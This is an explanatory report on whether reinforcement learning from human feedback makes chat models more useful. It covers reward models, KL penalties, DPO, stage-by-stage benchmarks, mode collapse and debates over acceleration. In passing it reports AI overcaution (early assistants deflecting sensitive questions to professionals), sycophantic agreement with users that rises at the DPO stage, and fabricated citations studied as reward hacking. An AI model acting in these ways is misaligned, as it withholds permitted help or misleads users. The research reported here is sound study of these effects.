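# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes chat models more or less useful

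## How a text predictor is turned into a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of its output. It is best known for its use in chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers first train a large neural network to predict text, then tune it so that its answers are closer to the ones people prefer. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT in January and ChatGPT in November. Other developers soon adopted it or devised cheaper variants.

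People who work with these models disagree about whether the tuning makes them more useful. Some say it turns a hard-to-control text generator into something a person can work with. Others complain of needless refusals, flattery and answers that are too similar, or suspect that tuned answers mostly look better than they are. Much of the dispute depends on what each training step changes and what quantity the developers try to maximise.

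### A base model continues text

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Its makers run a vast body of writing through it and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. To generate text, the model picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again. This procedure doesn't treat a question as something to answer. On the web, an answer may follow a question, but so may another question or a list of links.

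*OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might produce more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Larger base models do this too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test questions that have leaked into training data, reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answers a multiple-choice question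 and then writes out the next questions of the exam, in order, with their answers.

How often a base model answers a question, rather than merely continuing the text, depends on the model and the prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and had another model judge whether each response was an answer or a continuation. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when given only the question. Wrapping the question in a short text about a user and an assistant made the DeepSeek and Llama models answer more often. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without the wrapping. A likely reason is that their pretraining text, as *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) points out, included question-and-answer pairs written by already tuned models. A base model is therefore a less clean starting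 point than it was in 2020, and comparing it with its tuned version may understate what tuning does, because the base model has already learned some of the same behavior from tuned models' output.

### From examples to a score

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to example requests, and developers continue training the base model on only these requests and answers, with the same next-token objective as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that InstructGPT's developers hired roughly 40 contractors as labelers and used about 13,000 prompts at this step, some from customers and some written by the labelers.

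SFT pushes the model towards one particular answer, token by token, but does not show it what to avoid. Comparisons between answers also show it which answers are worse. They are often easier to collect than written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, because a person who could not write a good answer may still recognise the better of two. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

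From these pairs developers train a reward model, which scores how well people would like an answer. In InstructGPT it began as a copy of an SFT model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that puts out a single number. The link between that number and people's choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

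Here r is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards split people evenly. A gap of one point means that about 73% choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points about 88%. Training lowers the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is about 2.13, and the weights get a correspondingly hard push. Only gaps count, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero.

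That single number leaves out a good deal about how raters disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. When 73% of judgments favor one response, the Bradley–Terry formula also treats them the same way whether every rater found the choice close or most raters firmly preferred that response and the rest firmly preferred the other.

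The last step is reinforcement learning, which for InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A further term, the KL penalty, lowers the score as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the SFT model, the starting point for this step. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

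### Reward against distance

Put in one line, the quantity that this last step maximises is

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers the tuned model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its starting probability. It is zero if tuning hasn't changed the probabilities. The number β sets how heavily the model is penalized for diverging from its starting distribution.

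There are two reasons for this penalty. First, the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so a very high score on a very strange answer may be a mistake. The second reason applies even if the reward model is perfect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among several if they tie, and so never gives a second-best answer, however good.

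With the penalty in place the optimum has a compact form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.25 |
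|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.30 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

At β = 1, multiplying the three starting probabilities by e, e² and 1 gives 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, 3.78, gives the fourth column. This mixture has the highest possible score, measured as reward minus KL penalty, at 1.33. Always giving the second answer would earn the full reward of 2 but have a KL penalty of 1.20, for a score of 0.80. Leaving the model unchanged would score 1.10.

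At β = 0.25, the penalty for moving away from the original model is a quarter as large. The multipliers are now e⁴, e⁸ and 1, and the second answer takes about 97% of the probability. The reward gap between the first and second answers is still one point, which means roughly one person in four would choose the first. Yet the tuned model now gives the second about 33 times as often. A mild preference among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the model if β is low enough, though how far this explains the narrowing of real models' output is an empirical question.

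Real training only approaches the target the formula describes, because nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt and sum over them to find Z.

### Two other ways to tune

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for the optimum around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

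reward = β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels in that difference because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the table, at β = 1, the second answer's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and the first's fell from 0.50 to 0.36. The logarithms of these two ratios of new to old probability differ by 1, which is the gap in reward. The reward gap can therefore be computed from the probabilities of the tuned and original models. DPO puts this gap directly into the loss and trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In its original form, it does not require generating new answers during training. This report uses "preference training" to mean RLHF, DPO and other tuning on judgements of which answer is better.

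In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning had an unambiguous check, so its developers did not have to train a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. Many developers also drop the KL penalty when using RLVR because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a rule-based check does not become unreliable when the model drifts. RLVR does not suit tasks that lack such a check, such as writing a condolence letter.

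### A late fix that became many stages

Preference training has a reputation as a post-hoc fix because it comes after pretraining, which has already settled most of what the model can do. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's tuning as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, and reasoned that it could teach little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The formula for the optimum is consistent with this view, since it multiplies starting probabilities and so leaves an answer that starts at zero at zero, whatever its reward.

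That description is now dated. Post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, now includes much more than preference training and uses more computing power. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, and expects the share to keep growing. He long argued that post-training only draws out what is already in the model, but on this account that is probably true only of lighter recipes.

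The number of stages has also grown. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still teaches the sequence of SFT, reward model and policy optimization, but adds that production systems rarely go through it just once. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, reinforcement learning across several domains, the training of twelve specialist models, and a final stage that distils all twelve into one. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training separate experts by reinforcement learning, merging their weights, looking for gaps and then doing another round of SFT. Even the RLHF stage may involve human judgement only indirectly. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the reward for that stage comes from an existing open reward model, with no new human labels.

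All this makes it hard to say what human feedback did. If a chat model beats its base model on some test, or loses to it, the difference covers every stage in between. To separate them one needs a copy of the model saved after each stage, and few developers publish those. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, do, for a pair of Swiss models that went through SFT, RLVR and DPO (the smaller one also had a brief final stage based on a published charter). The 70-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

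| Test | After SFT | After RLVR | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (does the answer obey checkable instructions?) | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval (does an AI judge prefer the answer?) | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |

RLVR accounts for the whole gain on IFEval, and DPO for nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval. Comparing only the first and last columns could lead a reader to credit preference training with both. The DPO column does not isolate the effect of *human* feedback, because another AI model, from the Qwen family, supplied the judgements. Each figure also applies only to this order of stages, since DPO started from the model that RLVR had produced.

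The same method can trace a fault to a particular stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the open model OLMo 3 through its stages and finds that undue agreement with users jumps at the DPO stage. Outsiders cannot do this for the commercial models that most people use. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) confines its main tests to open models because closed ones come with no base model to compare against. Anthropic (2026), in its public summaries of the Claude models, mentions "substantial post-training" after pretraining but does not list the stages. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model therefore gives evidence about post-training as a whole, and about preference training only if something else rules out the other stages.

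### Four meanings of "useful"

The word "useful" causes as much trouble as the stages do. Take a programmer who asks a chat model to repair a faulty function.

One test of an answer is whether raters prefer it. A reward model learns to predict this preference, which was also the main measure for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers had not written the prompts, so they could misjudge what the customer wanted. A rater may also favour the tidier of two explanations without running the code.

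Completing a task is different from giving a response people like. Code has to work, and a curt answer with the right correction is more useful than a gracious one with the wrong correction. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains directly for task completion where the result can be checked. Either can improve without the other, as an early example showed. Kahn reported that reviewers much preferred InstructGPT's responses, although it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests.

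A model can also be useful because it handles many kinds of work. The programmer may next want twenty different names for a product, a page in the style of a Victorian novelist, or a probability to use in a calculation. Evaluators cannot detect a loss of breadth by scoring single answers, because each of the twenty names may be good even if they are all nearly the same. They have to compare repeated samples and test many tasks, including ones that the people who wrote the training prompts never thought of.

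The final question is whether the user is better off afterwards. The programmer may come away with working code and a false belief about why it works, or with praise for a design that should have been scrapped. A rater who judges an answer just after reading it cannot see this. To find out, researchers would have to follow users, sometimes for weeks, and compare them with people who used a different model or none.

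## The case that preference training makes models more useful

People who credit preference training with making models useful mostly argue that it makes existing abilities easier to use, rather than adding many new ones. In their view, a base model can already summarise a report or explain a piece of code, but getting it to do so takes some skill in prompting, while anyone who can type a request can use a tuned model. They argue that most users gain more from this than from a model with somewhat more knowledge that is just as hard to steer.

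Ouyang and colleagues chose two examples to illustrate the difference. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked what a list in a short Python function was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. GPT-3 does answer the Python question about half the time, which is consistent with having the ability but using it unreliably. The tuning data was more than 96% English and contained very little code, so the labelers had barely covered either kind of request.

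### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

InstructGPT is now several generations old, but its developers compared it with most of the cheaper alternatives, which later developers have often not done. The contractors who supplied the demonstrations also ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts and then judged the results. The test prompts came from customers whose requests had played no part in training. The largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, did as follows against other versions of GPT-3 of the same size:

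| Alternative | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 as it stood | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing worked examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the labelers' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. This doesn't show that the small model knew as much, because about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where following the request probably matters more than recalling facts.

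The 71% figure is the closest test of the claim about access, because it compares tuning with skilful prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the one that their reward model scored highest. They used the same text for every request, so an expert who wrote a new prompt for each task might have narrowed the gap further. The test requests also came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

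The comparison with SFT is the best measure of what preferences add. InstructGPT and the SFT model started from the same GPT-3 and learned from the same demonstrations, so the rankings and the reinforcement learning account for nearly all the difference between them. InstructGPT also trained on some ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, but this hardly changed the ratings. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, a solid gain, though well short of the usually quoted 85%. The comparison is also uneven because labelers spent extra time ranking answers to 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and they could have used that time to write more demonstrations.

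On tasks such as summarization, where answers should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 was untuned, so some or all of the improvement may have come from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training.

Preference training took little computing compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, developers would get more from tuning existing models than from training larger ones.

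### Who the judges were

InstructGPT evidently learned something more general than the tastes of the 40 contractors it was trained to please. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test that the first group passed. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The team also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were 69.6% accurate, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices the models had been trained on.

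It is harder to say how much more general the result is. The second group came through the same two hiring firms as the first. The original labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers wrote their instructions and settled doubtful cases with them in a shared chat room. The prompts came from customers admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own staff. Neither group of labelers had written the prompts or needed the answers. If paid readers in general favour answers that sound thorough, checking the result with a second group of paid readers will not reveal that preference.

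The instructions given to labelers can directly shape how a model answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that they had caused this habit by telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

Anthropic's raters were in a somewhat better position to judge, because they held their own conversations with the models (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn, these crowdworkers saw two answers, picked the better one and continued from there. The baseline was a model trained to behave as if its prompt always began with sample dialogues featuring a helpful assistant, which made it a stronger baseline than a bare base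 model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models, and most liked the ones that Anthropic retrained roughly every week on fresh comparisons. To test whether fresh data helped for reasons other than quantity, the team trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the oldest data and the other a mixture of old and new. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture.

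The team also hired professional writers to compose example conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the main RLHF model's answer to the writer's 56% of the time. But Bai and colleagues considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions", and they thought the model was probably much less valuable than a sophisticated human assistant.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" drew the broad conclusion that there was "little reason" to deploy models without such tuning. That conclusion rested partly on benchmark results, which depended on the size of the model, and early versions had answered almost any sensitive question with advice to seek professional help. The ratings also had a weakness, even though raters judged the models in conversation. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, and they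 often chose answers containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

The two studies provide good evidence that people, including those whose judgements were not used in training, prefer tuned models for everyday requests. They provide less evidence about whether the answers were right.

### What the preference stage adds in a recent model

Benchmarks with known answers can help with that, provided someone publishes the scores after each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, do so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that releases its training data and intermediate models. This is how their 32-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, changed:

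| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (AI judge's preference) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
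| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO sharply raised the AI judge's scores, as expected, and the final stage reversed part of that gain. The gains in mathematics, programming and logic are more surprising if preference training only makes a model more pleasant, because a grader can check those answers and tone does not affect whether they are correct.

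The preference pairs used to train Olmo 3 mainly taught it the difference between competent and incompetent work. For many prompts, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model, and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny one, and assumed that the larger model had done better. For others, GPT-4.1 ranked answers from several models. No people compared the answers, and the researchers say they used preference tuning to raise capability.

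The Olmo 3 team also found evidence that the contrast between good and bad answers matters, not just the good answers themselves. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out long reasoning before it answers, worse. Pairing answers of the same kind with much poorer ones and using DPO improved it. The size of the contrast also mattered. For an experimental 7-billion-parameter chat model, GPT-judged pairs drawn mostly from strong models raised the average score on nine tests from 51.9 after SFT to 55.4, no better than the previous generation's preference data had done. Making sure that weak models contributed answers, and always rejecting the worst one, raised the score to 57.4, and adding the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

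The benefit varies with the model and the amount of training. Olmo 3 Think 32B had already learned a great deal about reasoning from SFT, and DPO added much less. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 66.2 to 70.7, but its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. The 7-billion-parameter chat model improved greatly at mathematics but slipped slightly on LiveCodeBench. More preference pairs did not always help. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising when the other two began to drop. The researchers tried various settings and chose among them partly by benchmark score, so a team that tuned its training less carefully could expect smaller gains.

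In an outside test of Olmo 3, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found no benefit at the preference stage. The paper examined how models weigh sources, and measured whether they distinguish a coherent description of an analysis from an incoherent one. The score fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.61 over two rounds of RLVR. Sensitivity to made-up statistics stayed near zero throughout.

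Olmo 3 strengthens the case by showing that preference training can add measurable skill on top of SFT, which goes beyond the original claim about access. It also narrows the case because, as with Apertus 1.5, the preferences came from AI models rather than people.

### A negative alignment tax

An "alignment tax" is whatever a developer gives up, in performance or money, to make a model behave as people want. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from around the release of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, argues that this tax can be negative, so that making a model better behaved also makes it more capable. Its main example is RLHF. According to the essay, GPT-4 is far more useful than GPT-4-base as well as better aligned, and the leading laboratories adopted RLHF because they had to compete, probably not because they feared a catastrophe. No one would have to persuade developers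 to adopt a safety technique that also made their models more useful.

Comparing GPT-4 with its base model is a weak test of RLHF because it cannot isolate RLHF's effect. In a more revealing test, Bai and colleagues took models that had already learned to write Python and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation containing almost no code. The 52-billion-parameter model then completed more of the functions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, than the same model without RLHF, and it kept its lead even when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. But when the researchers put a couple of worked code examples in the untuned model's prompt, it did slightly better than the RLHF model. The RLHF model also showed no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code. On this test, RLHF helped people who do not know how to prompt and was roughly neutral for those who do, as the argument about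 access predicts.

In Olmo 3, preference training improved skill without reliably improving safety. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter chat model's MATH score by 12 points, while its safety score fell by about 3. The safety scores of the smaller chat model and the reasoning models rose slightly at the same stage. The preference pairs included some prompts about safety, but the researchers chose the answers mainly for differences in ability. A method developed for alignment has therefore proved good at raising capability, but this doesn't show that alignment itself makes models more capable.

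In the essay's comments, one reader made a similar point, suggesting that RLHF improves both helpfulness and harmlessness only because raters reward them together. The reader suggested that a model rewarded for helpfulness alone would probably be even more capable, so training for harmlessness carries a positive tax in the form of refusals. The authors replied that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-base goes far beyond refusals. This is true, but it does not separate the effect of rewarding helpfulness from that of rewarding harmlessness. The authors agreed with another reader that alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave safe systems harder to build than dangerous ones.

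The essay's argument is most convincing as an explanation of why companies adopted RLHF. Customers wanted models that followed requests, and a developer that skipped it would have had a worse product.

### The objection that it sped up commercial AI

Some critics agree that RLHF makes models more useful and object to it for that reason. They argue that more useful models bring in more money, which pays for faster development, so dangerous systems may arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

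Christiano (2023) responded to this objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, intending it as a first step towards methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Researchers could not build those methods, or learn where they fail, until they had the simple version working.

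In response to the charge that RLHF sped up AI development, Christiano thought that it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. Christiano also disliked the idea of slowing AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing a better tax code to keep taxes painful and turn voters against them. If models seem less capable than they are, the public will find out later and more suddenly, leaving less time to study systems that are close to dangerous.

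A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic wrote that RLHF was "the only substantial difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In the critic's view, ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic added that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF in the year and a half or more since GPT-3, except Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI.

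Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought SFT on well-written dialogues would have had much the same effect. He also believed that RLHF would have been used anyway. In another reply, he said that John Schulman's team, which he thought had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have come to RLHF or something equally good.

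As with InstructGPT, the disagreement is about how much preferences add to SFT. Christiano cited two OpenAI models from 2022, judging text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning. But a commenter in the same discussion pointed out that OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on model answers that human reviewers had rated highest, so human preferences had already shaped it. Comparing the two models can show what reinforcement learning adds to a simpler use of human ratings, but not what the ratings themselves add. The models may also have differed in their other training data.

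The two sides ended up closer on the size of the acceleration than they began. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept $10 billion as a rise of 2% to 5%, and guessed that it might bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by a week or two at most. Not releasing ChatGPT at all might have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up progress perhaps three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. Both sides were guessing, and neither gave a model that an outsider could check.

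In a footnote added much later, Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up the industry by a few days. He still calls RLHF "great", but says that people overestimate its practical effect compared with the training developers would otherwise have used. Anyone who credits RLHF with ChatGPT's success cannot easily defend it by saying it did little to speed up the industry, because the less it did so, the less it can have done to make the product useful.

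## The case that untuned models are better for some work

Some people who work closely with base models think tuning discards valuable variety. A base model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so it can continue a text as any of them might, and differently each time. On this view, tuning replaces that variety with one dependable assistant. That works well for a person whose question has one good answer, but less well for a novelist or for a researcher who wants to know how a thousand different people would answer a survey.

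### Where the view came from

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an influential early statement of this case, is a Conjecture post that a researcher writing as janus published three weeks before ChatGPT's release. It compared davinci, the GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned version that OpenAI offered to customers. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model replied in nearly the same words each time that there is no one answer, often giving more than 99% probability to each successive token. If janus changed a few words partway through the reply and let the model continue, it usually drifted back to the same ending, once word for word. janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Researchers call this sharp loss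 of variety mode collapse.

janus found that raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities before the model picks a token, made little difference at 1.4 and made the text incoherent at 1.9. Changing the prompt worked better. When the tuned model had to imitate a Python interpreter printing a random number, its choices were more even than the base model's, so it had kept at least some of its range.

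janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, even in its title. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus explained that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Commenters confirmed that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), partly on model answers that labelers had rated highly. According to Jan Leike, few if any of those answers came from base models, so the SFT may have copied habits produced by earlier tuning. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the collapse was worse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. janus's observations therefore provide evidence about tuning in general but little about RLHF in particular.

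A second story comes from Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, who tested GPT-4 before its release by having it write code that draws a unicorn. Bubeck said on Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast that this was when it became clear that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn is. People also credit Bubeck with reporting that the drawings got worse as OpenAI trained the model for safety. Even if that is accurate, it is weak evidence, because it rests on a single prompt and a model's drawings vary from one attempt to the next. A fair test would need many drawings from each version and judges who did not know which version made which drawing. "Safety training" could also refer to several different stages of training. And a worse unicorn would show a loss of skill, which is a different complaint from janus's.

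### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter base models of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of each. Three used the Tülu 3 recipe: one had only SFT, one had DPO, and one had the full sequence, which ends with reinforcement learning. The fourth was Llama-Instruct, Meta's chat version.

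In the first test, each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. Both the base and tuned models gave 7 most often, but on a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the tuned models were roughly ten times worse, or more. Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem here either, because much of the added variety came from answers that were not valid numbers.

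The tuned models did much better when asked for ten numbers in a row. Three of the four larger ones used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats. A random run of ten numbers typically contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models' runs also most often had three repeats, while every tuned model's runs most often had none.

Predictability has a cost in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts wrote a program that looks up the model's probabilities for its next move in rock-paper-scissors and plays whatever beats the likeliest one. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. In hide-and-seek the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the likeliest one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models:

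| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | +71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model also came first in both games at the smaller size. In rock-paper-scissors, it tended to give its most likely move a probability of about one half, while the larger Llama-Instruct sometimes gave a single move a probability close to one. These scores are close to a worst case, because a real opponent cannot see a model's probabilities and would have to infer them from past rounds.

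For the poetry contest, West and Potts had three of the 70-billion-parameter models (the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu version) write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic they entered five poems per model. Paid raters compared the poems in pairs, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference, which made 12 contests and 720 comparisons. The number of contests each model won was:

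| Judged for | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tülu, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Raters tended to prefer more pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), but their preferences had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). A model trained on raters' choices will presumably learn to write pleasant verse. The printed poems are consistent with this, as all five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly".

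The test was small, though. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, and if the three models were equally original, the base model would still win every contest about once in 81 tries. Counting only winners also favours a model whose work is uneven, and the base model's poems had the worst median rank for overall preference, 10.5 out of 15. Each poem's originality was judged only against the other 14 poems. The winner on sleep, for example, imitates old-fashioned verse and uses the word "thy".

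### Standing in for people

Some social scientists and market researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents. Whether a base model or a tuned one does this better depends on how they ask. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separated two methods. In the first, the model answers many times as an individual, in its own words, and the researchers add up the answers. In the second, the model estimates directly what percentage of people would choose each option. They tried both on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, for the general public and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. The error below is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's results to match the real ones:

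| Model | As individuals, base | As individuals, tuned | Estimating, base | Estimating, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at answering as individuals. On the first measure, though, they barely beat splitting the answers evenly among the four options, which gives an error of 0.271. They did better on a second measure, which treats a near miss such as "agree" for "strongly agree" as a smaller error. They also kept more of the pattern of differences between groups, though they shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size. The tuned models roughly doubled the differences, exaggerating the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The most accurate result came from a tuned model, Claude Opus 4.6, which estimated the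 percentages with an error of 0.142.

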